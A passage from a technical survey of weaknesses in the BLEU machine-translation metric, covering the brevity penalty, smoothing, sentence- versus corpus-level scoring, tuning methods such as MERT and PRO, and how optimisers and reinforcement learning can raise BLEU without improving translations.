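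When Song and colleagues removed the penalty, BLEU's agreement with human rankings of single sentences fell from 0.2116 to 0.1879, a much bigger drop than they found for clipping. When they replaced precision with recall, removing the penalty instead raised agreement from 0.1942 to 0.2387. Recall already lowers the score of short output, so the penalty seems to have lowered it a second time for the same fault.

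The advantage of recall mostly disappeared in their other tests. For ranking whole systems, their best recall variant had an average correlation of 0.7928, against 0.7955 for BLEU. They also tuned a system on recall with the brevity penalty left in. Judges preferred the BLEU-tuned system in 32% of comparisons and the recall-tuned one in 28%. The experiment was small, so this is weak evidence that BLEU was better, but it does not suggest that recall is a better target.

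Rewarding recall also encourages guessing. Before its penalty for scattered matches, METEOR's score is 10m/(c + 9r), where m is the number of matching words, c is the candidate's length and r is the reference's length. With a 20-word reference, adding a useless word to a 15-word candidate with 12 matches lowers the score from 0.615 to 0.612, so padding no longer helps. But if the candidate has 20 words and 16 matches, adding a guess raises METEOR's expected score when the guess has more than an 8% chance of matching. Single-word precision would require more than 80%. A generator trained on such a score could therefore gain by listing alternatives, although the penalty for scattered matches would discourage some of this.

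Correlation with human ratings may not reveal this kind of weakness. Chiang and colleagues designed a metric with adjustable penalties for inserted and deleted words, and compared it with human judgements from a 2007 evaluation. Its average correlation was 71.6% with their chosen settings, but rose to 78.9% when they changed the settings to reward spurious insertions without limit and penalise deletions. They attributed this to the small number of systems in the dataset, and suggested that such datasets include a few deliberately bad systems that produce very short or very long translations.

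## Length measured over a whole test set or one sentence at a time

The worked examples so far treat one sentence as the whole test set. In BLEU as IBM defined it, c is the total length of the outputs, r is the total length of the references, and the brevity penalty applies once to those totals. Suppose two references have 20 words each, and a system translates one sentence with 25 words and the other with 15. The outputs and the references both total 40 words, so there is no penalty, although one translation is a quarter shorter than its reference.

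Many training methods need a score for each output, so they compute BLEU on one sentence at a time. This closes the loophole in the totals but changes the balance between precision and the brevity penalty.

### Long output on easy sentences pays for short output on hard ones

In 2008 Chiang and colleagues described three ways to exploit the totals. They had encountered all three while comparing versions of the same system, which is the use IBM intended for BLEU. They traced the problem to BLEU's lack of a property they called decomposability, under which improving one sentence always raises the overall score and damaging one always lowers it.

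One case involved Arabic newswire and weblogs. Newswire was easier to translate, and its references were also shorter relative to the source. In one dataset they had 1.3 to 1.37 English words per Arabic word, against 1.52 for weblogs. Chiang and colleagues tuned one system for each genre and another on a mixture of the two. The mixed system wrote about 1.35 English words per Arabic word whatever the genre, which was too many for newswire and too few for weblogs. (Scores from here on are often multiplied by 100, as is usual in translation research.)

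| Test set | Mixed system: BLEU | Length ratio | Separate systems: BLEU | Length ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newswire | 47.9 | 1.14 | 51.1 | 0.98 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 0.87 | 16.8 | 0.95 |
| Both together | 31.5 | 0.97 | 30.4 | 0.96 |

The mixed system scores lower on each genre but higher on the two combined. On weblogs alone, its length ratio is 0.87, and the brevity penalty lowers its score by 14%. In the combined test set, its surplus newswire words make up for most of the missing weblog words, and the penalty shrinks to 3%. The system still benefits from writing less where it is likely to be wrong. Without the brevity penalty, its weblog score would be about 18.9, compared with 17.7 for the specialised system. This effect was unplanned and resulted from applying the same level of wordiness to both kinds of text.

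Another case concerned the sign test, which checks whether one system is significantly better than another. The test replaces the baseline's outputs with the rival's, one sentence at a time, and counts how often the baseline's overall score goes up. If the baseline's 1,000 outputs are on average half a word longer than the references, any single replacement can be about 500 words short before the penalty applies, so even an empty one escapes it. Chiang and colleagues had two versions of a system with scores of 29.6 and 29.3 and length ratios of 1.02 and 0.97. The test found each version significantly better than the other. When the short version was the baseline, each longer replacement reduced its penalty, so length explains both results.

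### Deleting whole sentences

The third case is the closest to gaming the score. Chiang and colleagues gave a Chinese-to-English system rules that let it drop a word instead of translating it, and tuning set how freely it used them. The system deleted 7.7% of the words in the test set, and its BLEU score rose from 39.3 to 40.1.

Some of those deletions were right, since Chinese particles and measure words often have no English counterpart. The number of matching n-grams rose at every length, so the gain did not come only from smaller denominators. Other deletions lost content. In one reference translation, urban construction is becoming a hotspot for foreign investment in Qinghai. The original system's translation was clumsy but kept the subject and the place. The system with deletion rules dropped both and wrote "become new foreign investment hotspot".

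To remove the legitimate benefits of deletion, Chiang and colleagues built a version that had to delete either all the words of a sentence or none. The system translated each sentence independently, so nothing from a deleted sentence could reappear elsewhere. It deleted 8.6% of the test words and had a BLEU score of 39.1, against 39.3 for the system that deleted nothing, which was not a significant difference. On the tuning data it deleted 10.2% of the words and both systems scored 37.7. METEOR, which includes recall, fell from 59.2 to 57.2 on the test set.

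The brevity penalty did not stop the optimiser from deleting whole sentences, even though each deleted sentence adds no words to the total. Chiang and colleagues used the shortest of several references to set each sentence's target length, so ordinary translations ran over their targets, and the extra words made up for the empty translations. Deleting sentences was plainly a bad way to translate, but it neither raised nor lowered the score.

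### A limit on each sentence's length credit

Chiang and colleagues proposed a strict brevity penalty that treats length as clipping treats repeated words. Each sentence gets credit for its own length only up to the length of its reference:

strict BP = exp(1 − R/C), where R = sum of rᵢ and C = sum of min(cᵢ, rᵢ)

Here cᵢ and rᵢ are the output and reference lengths for sentence i. In the example with outputs of 25 and 15 words, C is 20 + 15 = 35, and the penalty is exp(1 − 40/35), or about 0.87 instead of 1.

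With this penalty, the sentence-deleting system scored 34.5, against 36.9 for the system without deletion. When Chiang and colleagues retuned the systems using the strict penalty, sentence deletion fell to 0.02% of the words in the tuning data and to none in the test set. The genre paradox also disappeared, with the separate systems now slightly better on newswire, on weblogs and on both together. The strict penalty raised BLEU's average correlation with human judgements from a 2007 evaluation from 67.1% to 71.9%, though this was measured on few systems.

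Word deletion was harder to suppress. The retuned system still dropped 5% of the test words, with no significant change in its score. The strict penalty stops extra words in one sentence from making up for missing words in another, but a system can still leave out a difficult part of a sentence and add words elsewhere in the same sentence.

China's 2008 machine translation evaluation adopted the strict penalty, and its organisers checked it on their own data. Zhao, Xie and colleagues found the same contradiction in the sign test, as they report in *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation*. They also deleted some of one of the four human translations and submitted the rest as if it were a system's output.

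| Deleted from the human translation | Shortest reference length | Closest reference length | Strict penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of the words | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 10% of the sentences | 1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

So a text with a tenth of its sentences missing can have a perfect BLEU score. This result comes mostly from the lenient choice of reference length. If the penalty uses the closest length instead, each intact sentence matches a reference's length exactly and has no extra words to offset the missing sentences. But real system output rarely matches a reference's length exactly, and the contradiction in the sign test also occurred with the closest length.

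In the same evaluation, the Chinese-to-English system with the highest BLEU score produced short output throughout. It wrote 21,524 words, while the shortest of the four human translations had 25,222. In one news story, a portrait in a woman's home had been edited by computer to show only two leaders shaking hands. The system's version of one sentence reads "Zhang Xiuhua, after computer processing, and other personnel have been only two people". When Zhao and colleagues had people rate 20 sentences for adequacy from 1 to 5, this system received 3.0 and a rule-based system received 3.7, although their BLEU scores were 0.281 and 0.228. The strict penalty narrowed the BLEU gap only to 0.263 against 0.219. Twenty sentences are few, but the case suggests that even a strict length guard cannot make up for an advantage in matching n-grams.

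If a metric averages the scores of single sentences with fixed weights, an empty translation loses its own score and cannot raise the others. Leaving out difficult words within a sentence may still raise that sentence's score. In Chen and Cherry's *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (2014), the system-level correlation with human judgements of translations into English was 0.72 for corpus-level BLEU and between 0.75 and 0.77 for such averages. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements than Corpus-level* (2024) reaches the conclusion in its title, but notes that the corpus-level score is still the usual choice and the default in standard tools.

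### Scoring a single sentence

Since a sentence without a matching four-word run has a BLEU score of zero, an optimiser often cannot tell a decent paraphrase from nonsense. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds something to the match counts so that no precision is zero. Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*, added one to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams for runs of two or more words. Later tuning software did the same for single words too. Researchers call the result BLEU+1:

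pₙ = (clipped matches + 1) / (number of n-word runs + 1)

Smoothing gives credit for matches that do not exist, which weakens the effect of clipping. The earlier output of seven copies of "the", scored against the references "the cat is on the mat" and "there is a cat on the mat", has two clipped single-word matches and none for longer n-grams. Its smoothed precisions are 3/8, 1/7, 1/6 and 1/5. No brevity penalty applies because one reference also has seven words, so BLEU+1 is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions, about 0.21.

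A fair translation of the same sentence, "a cat sat on a mat", has four matching words out of six and one matching pair, "a cat". Its smoothed precisions are 5/7, 2/6, 1/5 and 1/4, and its score is about 0.33. The string of "the" therefore scores more than 60% as much as this translation.

The score nonsense gets depends on the smoothing method. Chen and Cherry compared seven methods, including Lin and Och's and the one in NIST's script, which replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4 and so on. The table shows the example's scores under three of the seven and under BLEU+1.

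| Smoothing | "the" seven times | Seven words that match nothing | "a cat sat on a mat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one for all lengths | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Add one for two words and up | 0.19 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Replace zeros by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Replace zeros by 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With add-one smoothing for all lengths, three-quarters of the score of "the the the the the the the" is credit that any seven words would get. Repetition still scores below the decent translation under every method, but that ordering isn't guaranteed. Six copies of "the" have a BLEU+1 score of 0.24, while "a feline sat upon a rug" has 0.22 because its only match is a single "a". The repetition therefore wins when the sentence is scored alone, though such a sentence would hardly matter over a test set.

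Smoothing still makes the score more useful. In Chen and Cherry's comparison, agreement with human rankings of single translations into English rose from 0.165 without smoothing to between 0.224 and 0.236 with it, which is still low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Och compared human translations of 872 Chinese sentences with about 1,000 machine translations of each. The human translations ranked about 237th on average by smoothed BLEU. An optimiser that works on single sentences therefore has many ways to beat a human translator's score without translating as well.

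### Why smoothing weakens the brevity penalty

Add-one smoothing changes BLEU's n-gram precisions but not its brevity penalty. The extra match it adds raises precision more in a short output, which has fewer real n-grams. Shortening a text therefore raises its smoothed precision even if the remaining words match the reference no better than the deleted ones.

Suppose the German-to-English system from the stock-phrase calculation produces a 20-word and an 18-word translation of a sentence whose reference has 20 words, and both translations match the system's average precisions. Without smoothing, the shorter translation scores 10.5% less because of the brevity penalty. With add-one smoothing, its four precisions are about 0.5%, 2%, 4% and 7% higher than the longer translation's, which offsets almost a third of the penalty, so it scores only 7.3% less.

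Measuring length one sentence at a time adds to the bias toward short output. A translation longer than its reference loses precision and gains nothing in return, whereas in a corpus-level score its extra words could make up for a shortage in other sentences. If a system keeps every sentence slightly short to avoid that loss, its whole output ends up short.

### Tuning on one score or the other

Statistical translation systems provide the best test of these effects because researchers tuned the same systems on both kinds of score. The standard tuning method was minimum error rate training (MERT). The system translates a tuning set with its current weights and keeps a list of the highest-ranked candidates for each sentence. MERT then searches for the weights whose top-ranked candidates, one per sentence, have the highest BLEU score as a set. The cycle then repeats with the new weights. MERT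 can use corpus-level BLEU because it always scores a complete set of translations.

Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, showed why this was not enough. They created tuning problems with known correct weights, and MERT rapidly lost the ability to recover the weights as their number grew towards 1,000. Their method, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), recovered them almost perfectly when the data had no noise. For each sentence, PRO draws 5,000 pairs of candidates, discards those whose scores differ by less than 0.05, and keeps the 50 pairs with the largest differences. It then trains a classifier to prefer the better candidate in each pair. On real translation, PRO did about as well as MERT with a small set of weights and could also handle thousands.

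PRO compares candidates for one sentence at a time, so it needs a score for each candidate. Hopkins and May therefore used BLEU+1, a sentence-level version of BLEU, instead of the corpus-level score. A third method, MIRA, also scores individual candidates, but it approximates the corpus-level score by adding each candidate's counts to a running total from recent sentences.

Users noticed that PRO produced translations that were too short. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, investigated the problem with Arabic-to-English systems, using NIST data with four references per sentence and transcribed talks with one. They repeated the experiment on the talks with the tuning and test sets swapped. The table shows the length ratios on the tuning data.

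| Method and target | NIST data | Talks | Talks, swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRO, sentence-level | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| PRO, corpus-level | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA, sentence-level | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| MIRA, corpus-level | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MERT, corpus-level | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

When the targets were swapped, PRO's output reached exactly the reference length with a corpus-level target, and MIRA's output became short with PRO's sentence-level target. The target therefore explains most of the bias. PRO's length ratios were still lower than MIRA's when both used the same sentence-level score, which suggests that PRO's way of choosing pairs also contributed.

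The shorter translations were better by the score PRO was meant to raise, the average over single sentences. On the tuning talks, that average was 32.0 with the sentence-level target and 31.5 with the corpus-level one. But the corpus-level score was slightly higher with the corpus-level target, at 27.06 compared with 26.96.

### Repairing the sentence-level score

Nakov and colleagues tried several repairs that keep a separate score for each sentence. The simplest adds one to the reference length as well as to the n-gram counts, on the grounds that an extra matching word in the candidate implies an extra word in the reference. A 20-word output with a 20-word reference still loses about 5% of its score to the brevity penalty, which encourages the system to write slightly more.

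Another repair, which they called grounding, removes the free credit by subtracting the precision that an output of the same length would have with no matches. In the example above, the score for the string of "the" drops from 0.21 to 0.05 and the score for "a cat sat on a mat" drops from 0.33 to 0.14, so repetition gets about a third of the sensible sentence's score instead of 62%.

They also tried removing the penalty's upper limit of 1, so that exp(1 − r/c) becomes a bonus for output longer than the reference. The table gives the length ratio on the tuning data and, in brackets, the change in BLEU on the test data compared with ordinary PRO.

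| Change to the target | NIST data | Talks | Talks, swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No smoothing | 0.987 (+0.13) | 0.970 (+0.12) | 0.953 (+0.04) |
| Grounding | 0.986 (+0.17) | 0.975 (+0.14) | 0.967 (+0.30) |
| One added to reference length | 0.988 (+0.20) | 0.987 (+0.04) | 0.991 (+0.65) |
| Both of the last two | 0.992 (+0.34) | 0.996 (−0.01) | 1.003 (+0.62) |
| Bonus for long output | 0.992 (+0.36) | 1.024 (−0.71) | 1.033 (−0.05) |
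| Corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 (+0.14) | 1.000 (−0.14) | 1.000 (+0.29) |

Most repairs brought the length closer to the references and raised the test score a little. The bonus helped on the NIST data but made the output too long on the talks, so the upper limit on the penalty does restrain length when there is a single reference. Even with a perfect length ratio on the tuning data, the corpus-level target produced test output on the talks that was 1.1% too long and scored slightly lower.

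These gains are all measured in BLEU. A longer translation that receives a smaller brevity penalty scores higher by definition, and nobody asked readers whether the longer translations were better.

Chen and Cherry found that the kind of smoothing made little difference to tuning. They tuned Chinese and Arabic systems to raise the expected sentence-level score, weighting each sentence by its reference length. With a small set of weights, no two of the eight settings, including no smoothing, differed significantly on the test sets. With about 7,000 weights, some differences were significant, but no setting was consistently best. These results are compatible with the length bias, since Chen and Cherry reported BLEU scores but no length ratios, and even the repairs to PRO changed BLEU by less than a point. The results suggest that a distorted penalty has limited effects when the optimiser only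 sets the weights of a system built to translate.

### Runaway length in PRO

If add-one smoothing causes the bias, the bias should be smaller for long sentences, because one extra match has little effect on the score of a 50-word sentence. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, therefore tuned PRO on the longer half of their tuning sentences. The test score fell from 47.8 to 44.7 because the output was far too long.

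In the first round of tuning, the better candidate in each pair was on average slightly longer than the worse one, so PRO learned to prefer longer candidates. This preference became too strong, and the next rounds produced extremely long candidates that the researchers called monsters. One of them begins "we are the but of the that that the".

| Round of tuning | Better candidates: words | Worse candidates: words | Worse candidates: BLEU+1 |
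| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 46 | 71 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 46 | 261 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 48 | 229 | 2.8 |

PRO keeps the pairs with the largest score differences, and the difference between a monster and an ordinary translation is always large. It also keeps candidates from earlier rounds, so the monsters stayed in the pool. As a result, PRO learned to tell translations from incoherent text but learned very little about telling good translations from mediocre ones.

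The monsters scored between 2 and 3 out of 100, while the better candidates scored about 52, so the system was not gaming BLEU. BLEU's precision, clipping included, gave low scores to the long output as IBM intended, but the system produced it anyway because of how PRO selected its training pairs. When Nakov and colleagues gave MIRA the same sentence-level target, it scored 47.6 on the test set and did not have this problem. When they gave PRO MIRA's target, its score fell to 21.4. Fixing the smoothing recovered only about one point. Excluding pairs whose lengths differed by more than ten words eliminated the monsters and brought the score back to 48.0.

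An absurd output during training can therefore come from a bad metric or a bad optimiser, and the quickest way to tell which is to check the output's score.

### Tuning copies the length habits of the references

Even when a score measures length over a whole test set, the reference translations define the right length. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, split tuning sets into short, medium and long sentences. They compared the verbosity of the references, measured in words per source word, with the verbosity of each tuned system's output on the same sentences. The correlation was 0.98 for MERT and 0.44 for a version of PRO with the monsters removed. PRO's output was slightly too short after tuning on short sentences and grew longer as the tuning sentences did, as one would expect if the added match distorts small counts most.

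The effect carried over to unseen test sets, where the verbosity of the output correlated with that of the tuning set at between 0.95 and 0.98. Guzmán and colleagues concluded that MERT tunes a system to produce a fixed number of words per source word. They also noted that verbosity is often a translator's stylistic choice and need not reflect fluency or adequacy. Tuning with the corpus-level penalty thus fits a system's output length to one set of translators, and the system loses points when the next set is wordier.

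When tuning with PRO, choosing longer sentences to tune on could replace a correction to the score. With one reference per sentence, Arabic-to-English output had a length ratio of 0.934 and a BLEU score of 28.9 after tuning on the full set. Tuning on the longest half of the sentences raised these to 0.969 and 29.5. Adding one to the reference length gave nearly the same results, 0.962 and 29.4. *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation* (2017) recommends tuning PRO on the longest half and reports that this also made tuning twice as fast.

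### What current training tools compute

Neural systems are still trained with sentence-level scores. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes a system trained to reduce 1 minus BLEU+1 on each sentence, and Google's researchers devised their own sentence-level score, GLEU. Reinforcement learning usually uses a policy gradient method, which samples outputs and makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. This requires scores that distinguish better outputs from worse ones, but one score for a whole batch gives them all the same reward.

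Filipek (2025), in *TensorBLEU*, gives this as the reason for a tool that computes a separate BLEU score for every output during training. The tool runs on the graphics processor that trains the model. On one such processor, it scored 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens each in 19 milliseconds, while the usual software took 764 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The tool can also pool a batch's counts into one corpus-level score, which Filipek calls "less useful" for training.

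TensorBLEU applies both guards to each output, and its scores agree with those of the sentence-level function in NLTK, a Python library for language processing. It offers three kinds of smoothing: adding a constant, replacing zeros with a small number, or replacing them with a series of shrinking numbers. As the example of "the" showed, the choice of smoothing can change the reward for the same nonsense from 0.04 to 0.21.

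It also counts tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, whereas IBM counted whole words. Four tokens in a row may cover only one or two long words, so part of the credit meant for fluent phrasing can go to spelling one word correctly. Filipek recommends using the score for comparisons during training and a standard word-based tool for published results.

Other recent work also scores one output at a time. *RVLF* (2025), on sign language translation, combines each output's BLEU score with ROUGE. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) adds a small BLEU term to a learned reward. With such rewards, a model cannot offset short translations of hard sentences with long translations of easy ones, because each output's length affects only its own score. In this respect, sentence-level BLEU is a better guard than the corpus-level score IBM defined.

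However, the bias towards short output may matter more. Both systems use a training method that samples several outputs for the same source and rewards each by comparing it with the rest of its group. *RVLF* describes the usual form, which standardises the scores within the group, so a small difference between poor outputs can count as much as a large one between good outputs. The comparison cancels out credit that every output gets equally, but not the extra credit that add-one smoothing gives to shorter outputs.

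A neural system can also train on pooled counts. Saunders, Stahlberg and Byrne (2020), in *Using Context in Neural Machine Translation Training Objectives*, grouped sampled translations of different sentences into artificial documents and trained on each document's BLEU score. This was more robust than training on single sentences and raised translation scores more. But it again lets a long translation of one sentence offset a short translation of another, at least within a document, unless the score includes the strict penalty.

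## Word order and meaning, which neither guard checks

Clipping and the brevity penalty depend on the candidate's n-gram counts and length, not on the order of the matching phrases or the meaning of the words. In 2006 Callison-Burch and colleagues argued that this makes BLEU far too permissive, since an average machine translation has millions of variants with about the same score. Most of those variants are nonsense, which is a problem for the premise that no other easily produced, bad outputs score high.

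### Rearranging a translation

Their example is the 18-word system output about a man being flown to Miami, in which 10 of the 17 pairs of adjacent words match the references. Cutting the output at the seven pairs that don't match leaves eight pieces: "appeared calm", "when", "he was", "taken", "to the American plane", a comma, "which will" and "to Miami, Florida."

A matching run of three or four words contains only matching pairs, so it always lies inside one piece. Reordering the pieces therefore breaks no match, and it doesn't change the length either. A candidate with k words and b matching pairs has k − 1 − b cuts and k − b pieces, so the number of possible orders is

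(k − b)!

In the example, there are 8!, or 40,320, possible orders. The original output scores 0.42 on BLEU, and every one of these orders scores at least that much, including "To Miami, Florida. Taken which will he was when to the American plane, appeared calm." Some score higher because reordering puts together words that also appear together in a reference, as when "which will" follows "plane".

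The number of orders falls quickly as translations improve. The German-to-English system from the stock-phrase calculation would match about four pairs in a 25-word output, which leaves 21 pieces and about 5 × 10¹⁹ orders. If it matched 20 pairs, there would be five pieces and 120 orders. In the 2005 NIST evaluation, the system with the second-best BLEU score produced some outputs with more than 10⁷³ orders, which requires at least 55 pieces.

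Rearranging a translation only preserves its score, so these counts show that nonsense can score as well as a mediocre translation. Nonsense can get a high score if it is made from the reference. A 20-word reference cut into four five-word pieces and shuffled scores at least 0.72. A translation system can't do this on new text because it doesn't have the reference, but an optimiser has it during training.

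However, reordering has to leave phrases intact to keep the BLEU score from falling. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested metrics on pairs of translations that differ by one deliberate error. When they shuffled all the words of a sentence, BLEU always scored the intact version higher.

### Changing the meaning

Words that match nothing in the references can also be replaced with any other words without lowering the BLEU score. Callison-Burch and colleagues gave the example of replacing "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters". They also assembled a candidate from fragments of different references. It begins "was being led to the calm as he was would take" and mentions neither Miami nor a plane, but it also scores 0.42.

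Replacing a matching word lowers the score, but the loss doesn't depend on how much the word matters. Suppose the only reference is "the doctor told Maria that she should not take more than two pills in one day".

| Change | Effect on the meaning | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "pills" becomes "tablets" | None | 0.815 |
| "not" becomes "now" | Opposite advice | 0.815 |
| "Maria" becomes "Anna" | Wrong person | 0.815 |
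| "two" becomes "nine" | Wrong dose | 0.815 |
| "not" is missing | Opposite advice | 0.820 |
| "the doctor" and "Maria" trade places | Wrong speaker | 0.793 |
| "told" becomes "warned" and "pills" becomes "tablets" | Almost none | 0.641 |

Each of the first four changes breaks one single-word match, two two-word matches, three three-word matches and four four-word matches. The precisions are 15/16, 13/15, 11/14 and 9/13, with no brevity penalty. Leaving out "not" breaks the same matches but also removes one n-gram of each length from the denominators. The precisions rise to 15/15, 13/14, 11/13 and 9/12, which slightly outweighs the brevity penalty of 0.936. The translation without "not" therefore scores a little higher than the one with "tablets", and much higher than the accurate translation with two synonyms.

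*DEMETR* tested whether metrics score an intact translation higher than a copy containing an error. BLEU did so for 80% of critical errors, such as a wrong name, a wrong number or an added negation, and for 72% of minor errors, such as a missing full stop. Karpinska and colleagues counted ties as failures, and a tie is likely when the changed word had matched nothing in the reference. Most of the neural metrics they tested detected over 95% of the critical errors.

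Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, ran a similar test on errors that matter to scholars. BLEU's score changed more when a romanised Chinese name was missing a space, which is harmless, than when a word was mistranslated, such as "pigeon" for "crow", or a subject was missing. They standardised the score differences within each metric, so the results compare the sizes of these changes and don't show that the errors raised BLEU's score.

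*It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) compared three overlap metrics with human rankings and concluded that BLEU was the least suited to sentences with negation. Newer metrics may have a milder form of the problem. According to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), automatic metrics often score a sentence much higher than human judges do when only its key word is wrong.

### Two disagreements with human judges

Callison-Burch and colleagues accepted that their variants were artificial, so they also looked for real cases in which BLEU measured quality poorly. In one, the 2005 Arabic-to-English evaluation, human judges ranked the human-edited entry first, but it came sixth by BLEU. BLEU explained 74% of the variance in fluency ratings among the six automatic systems, but only 0.2% when the edited entry was included. Adequacy ratings showed the same pattern.

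One sentence from that evaluation shows how this can happen. In the reference, Iran had announced that Kharazi would boycott a conference. The system that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott and wrote that "he stood accused Iran of interfering". The edited entry conveyed everything, but used "will not attend" and "interfering" where the reference had "would boycott" and "meddling".

| | Second by BLEU | Edited entry |
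| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | 27, 20, 15, 10 | 24, 19, 15, 12 |
| Adequacy, two judges (1 to 5) | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |
| Fluency, two judges (1 to 5) | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |

The other case compared Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems for French to English. One statistical system was trained on the full Europarl collection of parliamentary debates, about 14 to 15 million words per language, and had weights tuned on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues chose the other, trained on 1/64 of the data, because its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's. Systran had the lowest BLEU score of the three, but when three judges rated 300 sentences from each system for adequacy and fluency, it did far better than that score suggested.

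In both cases BLEU mainly undervalued good translations that used different words from the reference. The test text for Systran also came from Europarl, which favored the statistical systems because they had learned the parliament's phrasing. These cases are better evidence that a good translation can score low than that a terrible one can score high, but they show that the ranking can be wrong even when nobody constructs a bad candidate on purpose.

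### Comparing versions of one system

Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing similar systems, though not for comparing systems that work very differently. They even accepted it for tuning weights until someone proposed a better metric.

This defence is reasonable because two versions of one system usually choose similar words and make similar mistakes, so BLEU's errors should affect both scores about equally and mostly cancel out. The high correlation among the six automatic systems in 2005 supports this. But Chiang and colleagues found exceptions when they exploited the length totals within one system.

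The defence becomes much weaker if someone produces the new version by optimising BLEU. The optimiser keeps changes that raise the score, whether they improve the translation or exploit an error in BLEU. Changes that exploit errors then accumulate in the new version, so the errors no longer cancel out.

Smith and colleagues, for example, searched directly for translations with higher BLEU scores, starting from an ordinary German-to-English system's output on 52 news documents. Their program made random changes, such as replacing a phrase or swapping two, and kept only those that raised BLEU. Both versions used the same stock of phrases, and the average score rose from 19.3 to 50.4. The researchers then compared the first 100 sentences without knowing which version was which. They preferred the original in 59 cases and the optimised one in 23, and judged 18 equal. Although they were judging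 their own experiment, a gain of 31 points should have produced an obvious improvement.

In one example, the reference is "in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system". The original output is poor but partly understandable, and contains the phrase "undermine these measures in the democratic system of the united states". The optimised output is "the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american". When each output is scored on its own, the original gets 0.21 and the scrambled version gets 0.58.

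Smith and colleagues concluded that BLEU is often a good measure of translations produced independently of it, but that searching for high scores need not produce good translations. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that neural metrics also became less reliable when they had been used to help select the translations being scored. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), written by the organisers of a large translation evaluation, warned that their automatic rankings might favour systems that use such selection, and said that human rankings would replace them.

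### Can a generator reach these outputs?

Bad texts with high scores refute the premise as a claim about BLEU's formula, but they don't show that training will produce such texts. The search by Smith and colleagues could check every change against the reference, and it didn't use the scores that normally keep a system's output fluent. An earlier version of the experiment, in *BLEU Is Not the Colour* (Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann, 2014), tracked the probability that a language model assigned to the text. This probability fell as BLEU rose, so a fluent generator would be unlikely to write the scrambled translations.

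We can use the Miami example to estimate how unlikely a fluent model is to produce a scrambled order. The example has eight pieces, with seven joins between them. If the model gives each unnatural join a probability of one in 1,000, a particular scrambled order has a probability of at most 10⁻²¹. All 40,320 orders together would then appear at most about four times in 10¹⁷ samples, so the large number of bad variants does not come close to making up for how improbable each one is.

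Reinforcement learning can only reward what the generator samples. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations in which the best-rewarded word hardly gained probability, even after a million steps, if it started below fourth place in the model's ranking. This limit keeps a generator from learning to produce scrambled text, but it also prevents many real improvements.

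Choosing among a few fluent samples is even safer. Pombal and colleagues generated 20 translations of each sentence with a large language model and chose the one with the best average BLEU score against the others. The chosen translations had a final BLEU score of 44.3, compared with 44.5 for the model's ordinary output. This method doesn't use the reference, so it could not have assembled fragments of the reference anyway.

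An optimiser can reach nonsense more easily if the same nonsense scores well against every reference. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation systems to raise their scores on six metrics. For English to German, the system trained on BLEURT, a neural metric, learned to output a garbled hotel review whatever the source sentence was. One version appeared 689 times in a test set of 3,003 sentences. Training on BLEU produced no such collapse, but it brought almost no further gain. A scrambled reference scores well on BLEU only against that reference, so a generator can't score well by memorising one and using it for every sentence.

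A generator that starts out fluent can still lose its fluency. Some generators trained on other overlap rewards ended up producing strings of function words. Scrambled text becomes a practical risk if training rewards each small step towards it and the generator is likely to sample those steps.

A generator is much more likely to produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning than one with scrambled word order. It may well sample "She should now take more than two pills" when the reference says "not". An otherwise identical translation with "not" scores higher, so BLEU does encourage the right word. But suppose the generator samples only two translations, one with "now" and the other with "not" but also with "warned" and "tablets" where the reference uses different words. The first scores 0.815 and the second 0.641, so training on BLEU would make the dangerous translation more probable.

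## Translation systems trained by reinforcement learning on BLEU

If a generator samples the two translations just described, reinforcement learning uses the difference between their scores to update the generator's parameters. From 2015 onwards, several groups trained neural translation systems this way, using BLEU or a similar metric as the reward, and BLEU usually rose. It is much less clear whether the translations improved, or even whether the reward caused the higher scores.

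### From a score to a training signal

A neural translation system writes one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence and the words it has already written. Ordinary training, called maximum likelihood training, gives the system the beginning of a reference translation and raises the probability of the next word.

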